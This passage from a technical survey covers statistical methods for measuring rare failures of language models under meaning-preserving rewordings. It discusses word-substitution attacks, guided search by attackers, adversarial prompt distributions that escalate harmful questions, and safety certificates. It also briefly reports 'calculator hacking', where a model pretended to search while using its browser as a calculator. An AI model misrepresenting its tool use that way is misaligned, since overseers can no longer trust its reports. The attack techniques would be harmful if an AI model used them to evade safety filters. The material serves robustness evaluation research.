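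Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, came closer to the right question. They started from a film review on which a synonym swap, such as "film" to "movie", didn't change the model's answer. They then altered other words until they reached a nearby sentence, which they called a vulnerable example, on which the same swap did change the answer. To check the swaps, they asked people to rate the sentiment of each sentence before and after the swap in 100 successful cases. They used the median of three ratings, grouped into negative, neutral and positive.

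The swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the vulnerable ones. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic similarity, but they did not ask the raters about meaning. A pair counts as preserved only if both sentences are rated positive or both negative, so a sentence rated neutral both times counts as changed. This matters for the vulnerable sentences because many are hard to classify. For example, "unflinchingly bleak and mysterious", where the swap replaces "bleak" with "somber", could be praise or a complaint. The same person would sometimes rate such a sentence differently a second time even if nothing changed, and the study did not have people rate identical sentences twice to measure this. The shares counted as changed, 15% and 29%, are therefore probably too high as estimates of how often the swap changed the rating.

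*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) measures validity as the share of human labels that match the true label, as a failure rate requires, and treats meaning as a separate item. *PromptRobust* (2023), which attacks the instructions given to language models, reports that five volunteers judged whether each of 100 altered prompts had the same meaning as its original and found at least 85% acceptable.

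### Odd but understandable wording

Defenders of these attacks can reply that people often write strange sentences and a good model should handle them. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". A reviewer would be unlikely to write that, but readers can still tell it's a compliment, so a model that classifies it as negative is wrong.

An altered text is admissible by definition if readers who see only that text still give the original answer, even if the wording is clumsy. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a survey of 378 people about word-substitution attacks, treats validity and naturalness as separate properties. A valid text keeps the properties of meaning that matter for the task, according to the paper's definition as quoted in *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras,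 2024). Naturalness is a further requirement, and attacks often don't meet it. When Morris and colleagues mixed real and altered film reviews, raters flagged 57% of the altered ones as computer-altered, against 19% of the real ones.

Whether naturalness matters depends on who writes the text. A spammer trying to get past a filter doesn't care whether the text sounds natural as long as recipients understand the offer. For a system that serves ordinary customers, odd texts are still valid inputs, but they are rare, so the perturbation distribution should give them little weight. The argument that naturalness doesn't matter fails when readers can no longer tell what the correct answer is. One attack that Zhang and colleagues reproduce changed "without benefit of song" to "unless benefit of song", and it's hard to say how a model should respond to the result.

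Models can learn to tolerate odd wording. Hauser and colleagues added random word substitutions to BERT's training texts and kept the original labels. TextFooler's success rate then fell from 90% to 30% on business reviews and from 85% to 52% on news, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary text. However, the substitutes could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.5 with the words they replaced, and the procedure was more likely to pick the least similar ones. Some substitutions must have changed a text's meaning, so the model probably also learned to keep its old answer when it shouldn't.

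### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers now use language models for much of this work. In an early comparison, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT and three English teachers rate the same pairs of news titles, 100 for each attack. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the second title preserved the meaning of the first.

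| Attack | Teachers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT gave higher scores in every row but also rated BAE the best of the three. It passed a basic check by giving identical titles a perfect 5. It was also far cheaper. In a companion experiment on judging short stories, one teacher charged $140 for 200 stories, while a similar model cost under $5.

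BAE comes first here but came last in the study by Hauser and colleagues, probably because the teachers rated whole titles and Hauser's workers rated single words. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average news item, while BAE changed fewer than two in the film reviews that Zhang and colleagues attacked. A text with one bad substitution can easily keep more of its meaning than a text with nine mediocre ones, so ratings of words can't replace ratings of texts, or vice versa.

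The figures for current judges are better, so ChatGPT's leniency in early 2023 is weak evidence about them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses an automatic pipeline to check reworded questions from three benchmarks. Five annotators then judged whether the two wordings in each of 1,072 pairs that the pipeline had kept "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) keeps a paraphrase only if several model judges all accept it. Human agreement was above 92% on all four datasets and at least 95% on three.

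These percentages measure agreement with the pipeline, and some disagreements must be human errors, but they suggest that between 2% and 8% of the rewordings that pass a modern filter are invalid. The rate seems no lower for longer texts. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge whether paraphrased chains of reasoning were equivalent to the originals. The model accepted 98 of 100 in science, 93 in mathematics and 92 in logic, where paraphrasing more often lost small nuances.

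Model judges also have weaknesses. Their verdicts can change when their instructions are reworded, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this variation. A judge's notion of the same meaning may also not suit the task. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains safety filters to give paraphrases the same score, lists "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that," although the first turns down the request without saying so.

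Human agreement limits what any of these checks can show, because if two careful people disagree about a text, there may be no fact about whether it is admissible. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024), the best agreement between two annotators was 77%, on the related task of judging generated text. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, annotators judging whether two prompts set the same task reached a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

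### What invalid texts do to a rare rate

A paraphrase filter that is 98% accurate is good enough for many purposes. *Same Question, Different Answers* finds that models give mismatched answers to a substantial share of paraphrases, and the pattern persists as the filter gets stricter. That failure rate is too high for invalid paraphrases to explain, but they can easily explain a low one.

Suppose a share $c$ of the sampled texts has a changed correct answer that nobody has noticed. On the other texts, the model fails with probability $p$, which is the rate we want. On the changed texts, the model departs from the old answer with probability $a$, and the experimenter, who still expects the old answer, records a failure each time. The measured rate is

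$$q = (1-c)\,p + c\,a$$

Suppose the true rate is $p = 0.0001$, with $c = 0.02$ and $a = 0.5$. Then $q = 0.000098 + 0.01 \approx 0.0101$, which is about 100 times too high, and nearly all of it comes from the invalid texts. To keep their contribution below a tenth of the true rate, $c$ would have to be at most 1 in 50,000. No human study of rewordings comes close to showing a $c$ that low. For a true rate of one in a million, the limit would be 1 in 5 million.

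The error is also larger for good models, because a model that is sensitive to changes in meaning has a high $a$. Suppose one model has $p = 0.0001$ and $a = 0.9$, and a worse one has $p = 0.001$ and $a = 0.5$. With $c = 0.02$, their measured rates are 1.81% and 1.10%. The first model fails a tenth as often but appears less robust. Training on random substitutions, as Hauser and colleagues did, could lower the measured rate just by lowering $a$.

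The formula also explains how a 2% share of invalid texts can be consistent with the much higher shares in the studies of attacks, which rated only texts that had already fooled a model. In the example, 2% of all texts are invalid, but they make up 99% of the recorded failures.

### Checking the failures by hand

Estimating $c$ and $a$ and subtracting their product from the measured rate doesn't work for rare failures, because the correction is so large that a small percentage error in it exceeds the rate being estimated. Even if $a$ were known exactly, people would have to judge about 49 million random texts to estimate $ca$ to within a tenth of $p$.

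It is much cheaper to have people judge a random sample of the recorded failures. If a share $v$ of those failures is valid, then

$$p = \frac{q\,v}{1-c}$$

and the $1-c$ hardly matters when $c$ is small. In the example $v = 0.000098/0.010098$, or 0.97%. With $m$ judgements, the relative error of the estimated $v$ is $\sqrt{(1-v)/(vm)}$, so a relative error of 10% requires

$$m = \frac{1-v}{0.01\,v} = \frac{100\,c\,a}{(1-c)\,p}$$

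| Invalid share $c$ | Measured rate $q$ | Valid share of failures $v$ | Judgements for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0401 | 0.23% | 43,500 |
| 2% | 0.0101 | 0.97% | 10,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | 16.7% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 0.00015 | 66.7% | 50 |

All rows use $p = 0.0001$ and $a = 0.5$. At the six cents per rating that Morris and colleagues paid, 10,200 judgements cost about $600, or $6,000 with ten raters per text. To collect 10,200 failures to judge, the experimenter also has to run the model on about a million texts, and only about 99 of those failures will be valid.

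Paying the raters is affordable, but their mistakes are a bigger problem. If they wrongly accept 1% of the invalid failures, the accepted texts include about as many invalid ones as valid ones, and the estimated rate doubles. Using ten raters per text would reduce careless errors, but probably not errors on sentences that mislead everyone in the same way.

It therefore makes sense to let a model judge sort the failures first. Out of 10,200 failures, a judge that accepts 95% of the valid ones and 5% of the invalid ones would pass about 94 valid and 505 invalid texts, leaving people about 600 to read. If they wrongly accepted 1% of the invalid texts, they would add five to the 94, an error of roughly 5%. The judge would also have rejected about five valid failures. People should read a sample of the rejected texts, because a stricter judge could discard many more valid failures and make the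 model look safer than it is. The 95% is an assumption. The agreement figures above come from ordinary paraphrases, and texts on which a model has just failed are likely to be harder to judge.

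## Random sampling and its statistical guarantees

The simplest way to find failures is direct sampling, which means drawing rewordings from the perturbation distribution, running the model on each and counting how often it fails. This requires no access to the model's internals and no theory of why it fails, but rare failures take a huge number of draws to find.

### The estimate and its error

Let $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ be independent draws from $D_x$. The direct estimate of the failure rate is the share of them that fail:

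$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x'_i)$$

Each $F(x'_i)$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent draws has the same expected value and a variance $n$ times smaller. To get the relative error, take the square root of that variance and divide by $p$:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

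When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is almost 1, and $np$ is the expected number of failures. The relative error therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, whether they occur in 10,000 draws or 100 million.

At a failure rate of one in a million, random sampling takes 100 million samples. That is nearly twice the 51,625,476 rewordings of the 20-word review, so running the model once on every rewording would take less computation.

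The required number of draws depends on $p$, which is unknown beforehand. One solution is to keep drawing until the 100th failure, though this never ends if the model never fails. If the 100th failure comes on draw $n$, then $99/(n-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of $p$ with a relative error of about 10%.

### When nothing fails

If a run has no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, and so is the standard error computed from that estimate. The true rate may still be above zero, so the tester needs an upper bound. A 95% upper bound comes from a procedure that, if the whole test were repeated many times, would give a number at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

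Hoeffding's inequality provides one such procedure. For any true rate $p$,

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more below $\delta$, set the right side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $n$:

$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The inequality gives the same bound for every $p$. That bound has to hold even at $p = 0.5$, where the draws vary most, so it is very loose for rare failures.

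The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If $k$ of $n$ draws fail, the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

The lower limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or more failures would have probability $\alpha$. A 95% upper bound alone uses $\alpha = 0.05$, while a 95% interval with both limits uses $\alpha = 0.025$ at each end. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation. Its actual coverage is usually slightly above 95% because $k$ must be a whole number.

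With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = \alpha$, and so

$$p_U = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{at 95\% confidence}$$

No failure in 5,000 draws thus bounds the rate below about 0.0006. Hoeffding's inequality, in its one-sided form, gives a bound 29 times higher from the same draws:

| Failures in 5,000 draws | Estimate | Upper bound, Clopper-Pearson | Upper bound, Hoeffding |
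|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00060 | 0.0173 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00095 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 | 0.0183 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0126 | 0.0273 |

The gap widens as the target rate falls, because the Clopper-Pearson sample size grows with $1/p$ and the Hoeffding sample size with $1/p^2$:

| Failure rate | Clean draws to bound it, Clopper-Pearson | Clean draws to bound it, Hoeffding | Draws to measure it within 10% |
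|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,979 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 million | 999,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion | 100 million |

If a model takes one second per response, 3 million draws take 35 days on one machine and 100 million take over three years.

A model that meets the target can also fail the test. A run of 3 million draws has only a 22% chance of containing no failures if the true rate is half the target of one in a million, and a 74% chance if it is a tenth of the target. To be fairly sure of certifying a model, a tester needs either a model whose true failure rate is far below the target or a longer run that tolerates a few failures.

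### Pooling draws around different texts

These guarantees assume independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 reviews at random, draws 5,000 rewordings of each and sees no failures. The $3/n$ rule would bound the global failure rate below 0.0000006 if all 5 million draws were independent, but rewordings of the same review are not.

Now suppose that one review in 2,000 fails on every rewording and the rest never fail, so the global failure rate is 0.0005. There is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 reviews fails. All 5 million draws then succeed, and the tester reports a bound more than 800 times too low. The rewordings of one review succeed or fail together, so they aren't independent evidence about other reviews.

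To see how much this matters in less extreme cases, let $N$ be the number of reviews and $m$ the number of rewordings of each. The variance of the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{Nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Here $\rho$ is 0 if all reviews have the same failure rate and 1 if each review either always fails or never fails. When $m$ is 5,000, a $\rho$ of 0.01 makes the variance 51 times larger, so the 5 million draws give about as much precision as 98,000 independent ones.

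When nothing fails, the safe upper bound on the global failure rate is 3 divided by the number of reviews, or $3/1{,}000 = 0.003$. The best remedy is to draw a new review for every rewording. The bound of 0.0000006 is still correct, but only for the average failure rate of those particular 1,000 reviews.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

The formulas also assume that the tester chose $n$ beforehand. Suppose the tester plans to show that the failure rate is below one in a million by making 3 million draws without a failure, but one draw fails. The tester then continues to 4.7 million draws, where a single failure gives the same upper bound. A second failure raises the target to 6.3 million, and a third raises it to 7.8 million.

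Each of these goals is a valid 95% test on its own. When they are used together, a model whose true rate is exactly one in a million has an 11% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%. A tester who kept sampling indefinitely would be certain to pass it eventually, because the running estimate would at some point fall low enough by chance. Discarding failed runs and starting again also raises the chance of passing. Over 14 attempts, the same model has a 51% chance of at least one clean run of 3 million.

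Stopping early is fine if the rule is fixed in advance and the calculation accounts for it, as with drawing until the 100th failure. Unreported runs are hard to detect afterwards, because a report of one clean run looks the same whether or not there were 13 others.

### Five thousand draws around each text

Yang and colleagues used direct sampling to investigate why word-substitution attacks succeed against most texts even though the same models seem to handle ordinary variation in wording well. They tested BERT and a BiLSTM, an older and simpler network that reads a text in both directions. The datasets were short film reviews (MR), long film reviews (IMDB) and SNLI, where the model labels a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it or doing neither. For SNLI, they reworded only the second sentence.

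They first attacked texts that the models classified correctly. Their own attack, pseudo-dynamic programming (PDP), changes one position at a time. At each step it keeps the altered texts on which the model is least confident of the right answer. It then finds the position where a change would most reduce that confidence and tries every substitute there. For comparison, they ran TextFooler and SemPSO, the attack by Zang and colleagues, with the same substitution sets. An attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words.

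| Dataset | Model | TextFooler | SemPSO | PDP | Words changed by PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BiLSTM | 55.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 10.4% |
| MR | BERT | 33.8% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 11.8% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 85.4% | 94.7% | 98.9% | 3.1% |
| IMDB | BERT | 71.4% | 87.1% | 89.9% | 2.9% |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 59.2% | 50.5% | 76.4% | 14.9% |
| SNLI | BERT | 63.6% | 58.7% | 84.5% | 15.1% |

Then they drew 5,000 random rewordings of each of 1,000 test texts per dataset, with up to 25% of the words changed, and measured the share that each model got right. They chose 5,000 to keep the error below 0.025 with a confidence of 0.995. (Hoeffding's formula asks for 4,794.)

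The attack made BERT misclassify 89.9% of the IMDB reviews, changing an average of 4.5 words. But for 90.66% of the reviews, BERT correctly classified more than nine tenths of the random rewordings. On MR, BERT exceeded that threshold for 90.97% of reviews and the BiLSTM for 79.22%.

The random rewordings also changed many more words than the successful attacks did. The average IMDB review has 215 words, so a limit of one quarter allows 53 changes, and uniform draws nearly always come close to the limit. BERT usually withstood dozens of random changes to a review, even though four or five chosen changes could make it fail. Failing texts therefore exist near almost every review but make up a small share of its perturbation space.

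The study can't show how small the failure rates are. A review counts as above nine tenths even if BERT fails on 9% of its rewordings, which would be a terrible failure rate for most purposes. An error of 0.025 is also too large to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 0.0001%. The same draws can support a tighter bound. For a review with no failures in 5,000 draws, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 0.001 even at 99.5% confidence, which is more than 20 times tighter than 0.025 but still 1,000 times too loose to establish a rate of one in a million.

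The guarantee also applies to each text separately, so across 1,000 texts, as many as five estimates could be expected to miss by more than 0.025. Dividing $\delta$ by 1,000 extends the guarantee to all the texts at once. This raises the requirement to only about 10,300 draws per text, because $\delta$ enters the formula through a logarithm.

Yang and colleagues took the 1,000 texts at random from the test data, and BERT misclassifies 7.7% of unaltered IMDB reviews. Any misclassified reviews in the sample would probably fail on most of their rewordings too. They could account for most of the 9.3% of reviews that fell below the mark, in which case the reviews BERT gets right are even more resistant to random changes than the overall figure suggests.

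### Random failures and deliberate search

Yang and colleagues conclude that these models are usually robust to word substitutions when nobody is attacking them. They compare a user's choice among synonyms to rolling a die. One objection is that an attacker doesn't choose words at random, so a rate based on random draws doesn't seem to measure robustness to attack.

Even an attacker who did roll dice would often succeed. When every independent try has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure, the formula for aggregate risk over $k$ tries becomes

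$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in 10,000 tries and 95% in 30,000. A program that sends ten requests a second makes 10,000 tries in 17 minutes. A low failure rate therefore gives little protection to a system that allows unlimited tries.

Guided search usually needs far fewer runs. For the 20-word review with five alternatives at each position, an attacker could test all 100 single-word changes and keep the one that brings the model closest to failing. The next step has 95 options because one position is used up, and five steps take at most 450 runs. The search succeeds if small moves towards failure add up, and the high success rates in the table suggest that they often do. The search also needs a measure of closeness to failure, such as the model's confidence, which a public chatbot may not provide.

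An attacker who can sample from the perturbation distribution and recognize a failure can thus succeed with at least the probability given by the formula. The failure rate gives no upper bound, because it doesn't measure how much better the attacker could do with a different search method.

Yang and colleagues' results show that the two measures can differ widely. BERT has almost the same share of texts above nine tenths on MR and IMDB, but PDP succeeds on 65% of the short MR reviews and 90% of the long IMDB reviews, probably because a longer text gives the attacker more words to choose from. On SNLI, the two measures rank the models differently. PDP breaks BERT more often than the BiLSTM (84.5% against 76.4%), but BERT is more robust under random sampling on all three datasets.

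A low failure rate is therefore poor evidence that a system will withstand attackers, though a high one is good evidence that it won't. An attack success rate, such as the 89.9%, doesn't measure how often ordinary customers would run into a failure. It also depends on the attack used, and TextFooler's rate against the same model was only 71.4%.

### Certificates over prompt distributions

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defends random sampling for current models on practical grounds. It argues that some failures are inevitable in such an enormous space of inputs, and that methods for proving their absence either don't scale to modern models or need access that companies don't give. A bound on the probability of failure is then the strongest guarantee available.

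Lumos is a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts and certifying a model on it. A typical program starts from a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. One example, from earlier work on safety in conversation, uses a graph of questions that invite harmful answers, with links between questions of similar meaning. Each run picks a question at random, follows links to two more, and asks the model all three in one conversation. A judge program checks whether every answer was safe. After $n$ runs, Lumos computes a Clopper-Pearson interval or a Hoeffding bound from the number of safe conversations.

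The same group's earlier certificates for social bias used pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the gender of the person mentioned. Each run adds the same random prefix, built from instructions meant to provoke biased answers, to both prompts. A classifier then checks whether the two responses treat the person differently. Other certificates cover questions drawn from medical databases.

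These designs partly answer the objection about attackers, because the distribution can itself describe an attacker. In one Lumos program, each new question is less similar to the harmful goal than the last if the model refused, and more similar if it complied. Questions within a conversation therefore depend on each other, but separate conversations are independent, so the interval is a valid bound on the success rate of that particular attacker.

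To keep runs independent, Chaudhary and colleagues require every outside tool to be stateless. A language model acting as judge, for example, must start a fresh session each time and can't reuse a stored answer. They also require each tool to behave the same way throughout the test. A company that updated its model halfway through would violate this condition. The certificate also depends on the judge's accuracy, because it bounds the rate of failures the judge reports, not the rate of actual failures.

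The main Lumos results concern common failures. Qwen-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with right turns in the rain. Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial prompt distribution, with 95% confidence. A few hundred draws are enough to establish rates like these. For rare failures, Lumos needs as many draws as any other direct sampling method. Calls to the model took 99% of the computing time in Lumos.

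A certificate, like any failure rate, holds only for the input distribution it was sampled from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turned the same 100 sets of random numbers into prompts in two ways, one of which took account of how tokens are spread in the model's internal representation. One model, Nemotron-9B, had a median response length of 592 tokens with one method and 20,003 tokens, the limit, with the other. An upper bound on the rate of runaway responses under the first distribution would give no guarantee under the second.

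### When small changes push in one direction

Changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can bias a model's scores as well as add noise to them. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied changes to a prompt's layout and small alterations to its text, such as typing errors, invisible characters and added markup. They found that the average score over many such versions often differs from the original prompt's score, and call this difference perturbation-induced bias.

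For example, suppose the original prompt has a score of −2, where zero or more means failure. If the changes did not shift the score on average, the altered versions would scatter around −2 and few would reach zero. If the changes added 1.5 on average, the scores would scatter around −0.5 and many would reach zero. Judging by the original's score alone would then underestimate the failure rate among the altered versions.

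Zhou and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 200 examples per task, with 200 altered versions of each example for each type of change. Layout changes lowered accuracy by an average of 26% for Llama, 18% for Qwen and 17% for Olmo, relative to their accuracy on the original examples. These averages overstate how much layout changes lower accuracy in general, because they kept only tasks on which the changes reduced accuracy by more than 1%.

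They also tried to certify individual examples from the scores. If the scores of the altered versions have mean $\mu$ below zero and variance $V$, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$P(\text{failure}) \leq \frac{V}{\mu^2}$$

The study certified failure rates of at most 10%, which requires the mean to be at least 3.2 standard deviations below zero. On average, this method certified only 9.4% of examples for Qwen and 7.9% for Llama under layout changes, and a version based on Hoeffding's inequality certified none. Accuracy on the altered versions of certified examples was close to 100%, so the certificates are sound but very conservative.

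Subtracting a predicted bias from each score raised the share of examples certified by Chebyshev's inequality to 55.7% for Qwen and 17.4% for Llama, but reduced accuracy on the original prompts by 3% to 5%.

This method can't give bounds low enough for rare failures, because a bound of one in a million would require a mean 1,000 standard deviations below zero. Simple counting gives a tighter bound even at the study's own scale. If a model is right on all of 200 randomly altered versions of a prompt, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5%, well below the 10% that the certificates allow. The bias itself is the more useful finding, because it offers an explanation of why failures cluster around some prompts and a way to reduce them.

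### Replaying real conversations

The distributions so far are all artificial, but a company with millions of users can get more realistic inputs from their conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses before releasing a model. OpenAI takes a real conversation with an earlier model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of bad responses is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

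Deployment Simulation estimates a global failure rate over real inputs. Each draw starts from its own randomly chosen message, so the method doesn't count thousands of variants of a few texts as independent evidence. The inputs aren't fully representative because the study excluded, for example, business customers and conversations with attached files.

The method's forecasts can also be compared with what happens after release, a check that most certificates lack. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

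Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which more draws would not have fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A Clopper-Pearson interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it can be narrow and still miss the real rate by a wide margin.

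To avoid choosing a convenient stopping point, Williams and colleagues announced in advance that they would measure GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release. Other choices still affected the results. Their first forecasts beat one of the existing methods with a p-value of 0.135 (lower values mean stronger evidence). The p-value fell to 0.006 after they improved the simulation, which they did before seeing the outcomes. They then corrected an error in the existing method after seeing the outcomes, which raised the p-value to 0.047, and they say this last result should not count as confirmation.

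The number of draws again limits what can be learned about rare behaviour. The team wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 responses, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. To be 95% sure that all ten would occur at least ten times, each needs an expected count of about 20, or a rate of 1 in 35,000. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a known behaviour at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 700,000 responses would contain 3.5 cases on average, with a relative error of 53%.

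When a category has no cases, Williams and colleagues add half a case to avoid an estimate of zero, which makes the estimate $0.5/(n+1)$. For 700,000 responses, that is 1 in 1.4 million. This estimate depends only on the sample size, so doubling the sample would halve it even if the model were unchanged. The 95% upper bound from the same data is about 1 in 234,000.

Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. If the failure appears, the estimated rate will be at least one in a million, ten times too high; otherwise it will be zero. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. This would reveal rare failures without requiring 100 times as many samples.

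## Exhaustive counting and proofs that no failure exists

Random sampling can lower the upper bound on a failure rate but never bring it to zero. Proving that the rate is exactly zero requires either checking every text in the perturbation space or finding a mathematical argument that covers them all.

### Finding, proving and counting

Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems: finding a failing text, finding the one with the fewest changes, proving that none exists, and counting all failing texts. Complexity theory classifies problems like these by how fast the computation needed to solve them can grow with the size of the input.

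Whether a failing text exists is a question in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is the failing text, and one run of the model checks it. Finding that text can be much harder. Suppose each position in the text has two allowed words, like an on-off switch. A neural network can compute any logical formula over these switches, so someone could build a model that fails exactly when a given formula is true. A method that always found failing texts quickly could therefore find switch settings that make any such formula true, whenever they exist, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

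Counting the failing texts is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The count shows whether any failures exist, so counting them is at least as hard as determining whether any exist, and it can be much harder. For example, setting A and B to true satisfies the formula "(A and B) or (B and C) or (A and D)", but counting all the solutions to long formulas of this form is #P-hard. A model's failures could follow the same pattern, so that an attack finds one quickly but computing the exact failure rate is infeasible.

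Approximating the failure rate is no easier in general. A method that always came within a factor of two of the true rate would have to distinguish zero from the smallest nonzero rate, so it would again determine whether a failing text exists. Random sampling avoids this difficulty because it guarantees only an absolute error, such as 0.025. All these results concern worst-case networks, and a particular trained model may be easier to analyse.

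### Checking every text

The problem becomes much easier with a fixed limit on the number of changed words. Let $n$ be the number of words in the text, $m$ the number that can be replaced, and $v$ the size of the largest substitution set. To get any text with at most $r$ changes, choose $r$ positions and then a word for each, where the original word is also an option. So

$$|\Omega_r(x)| \leq \binom{m}{r}\,v^r \leq (nv)^r$$

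For a fixed $r$, the number of perturbed texts is polynomial in the length of the original text, so a computer can check them all. Yang and colleagues point out that the list of checked texts is a proof that others can verify. Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether a program that reports no failures is right or has a bug.

Polynomial growth can still be too fast in practice. With five alternatives for every word, the numbers of texts are:

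| Changes allowed | 20 replaceable words | 215 replaceable words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,076 |
| 2 | 4,851 | 576,201 |
| 3 | 147,351 | 205 million |
| 4 | 3,175,476 | 54 billion |

Checking 54 billion texts at 1,000 per second takes 1.7 years. The result also doesn't apply when the limit is a share of the words, such as 25%, because $r$ then grows with the length of the text and the count is exponential again.

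For short texts, enumeration can give the exact failure rate in about as many runs as sampling needs to bound it. Checking all 3,175,476 versions of the 20-word review with up to four changes takes about as many runs as the 3 million failure-free draws needed to bound the rate at one in a million. If no version fails, enumeration proves that the rate is zero.

Yang and colleagues ran this check on 200 random test texts per dataset and stopped at the first failure. The table gives the share of texts that they certified, meaning that no allowed rewording made the model fail:

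| Dataset | Model | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| MR | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| IMDB | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| SNLI | BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

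For BERT on IMDB, certifying one review took 247 seconds on average with two changes and 6,448 seconds (nearly two hours) with three. Yang and colleagues did not report results for four changes on IMDB because the check takes too long.

The running times suggest that many certified texts passed because they had few rewordings. For BERT on MR with four changes, the check took 257 seconds on average to find a failure and only 46 seconds to certify a text, even though a check that stops at the first failure should be quicker on failing texts. On SNLI, the averages were 3.17 and 0.04 seconds. A text with no synonyms in the dictionary is certified automatically, so the certified share depends partly on the dictionary's coverage.

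A certificate for a few changes may also cover little of a larger space. Suppose the 20-word review has no failures with up to four changes, but the limit is five. The certificate covers 6.2% of the texts, so under uniform draws the failure rate could be as high as 93.8%. If the number of changes is first drawn uniformly from zero to five, the certificate covers five sixths of the probability and the failure rate is at most 16.7%.

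### Every word in the vocabulary

If only one word changes, enumeration can cover the whole vocabulary instead of a list of synonyms. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) replaced each word of a text, one at a time, with every word in the classifier's vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a news item of 43 words, the average in their data, has about 1.3 million versions. They tested BERT classifiers of news topics (AG) and short film reviews (MR) on about 1,000 correctly classified texts each. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG and 115 for MR.

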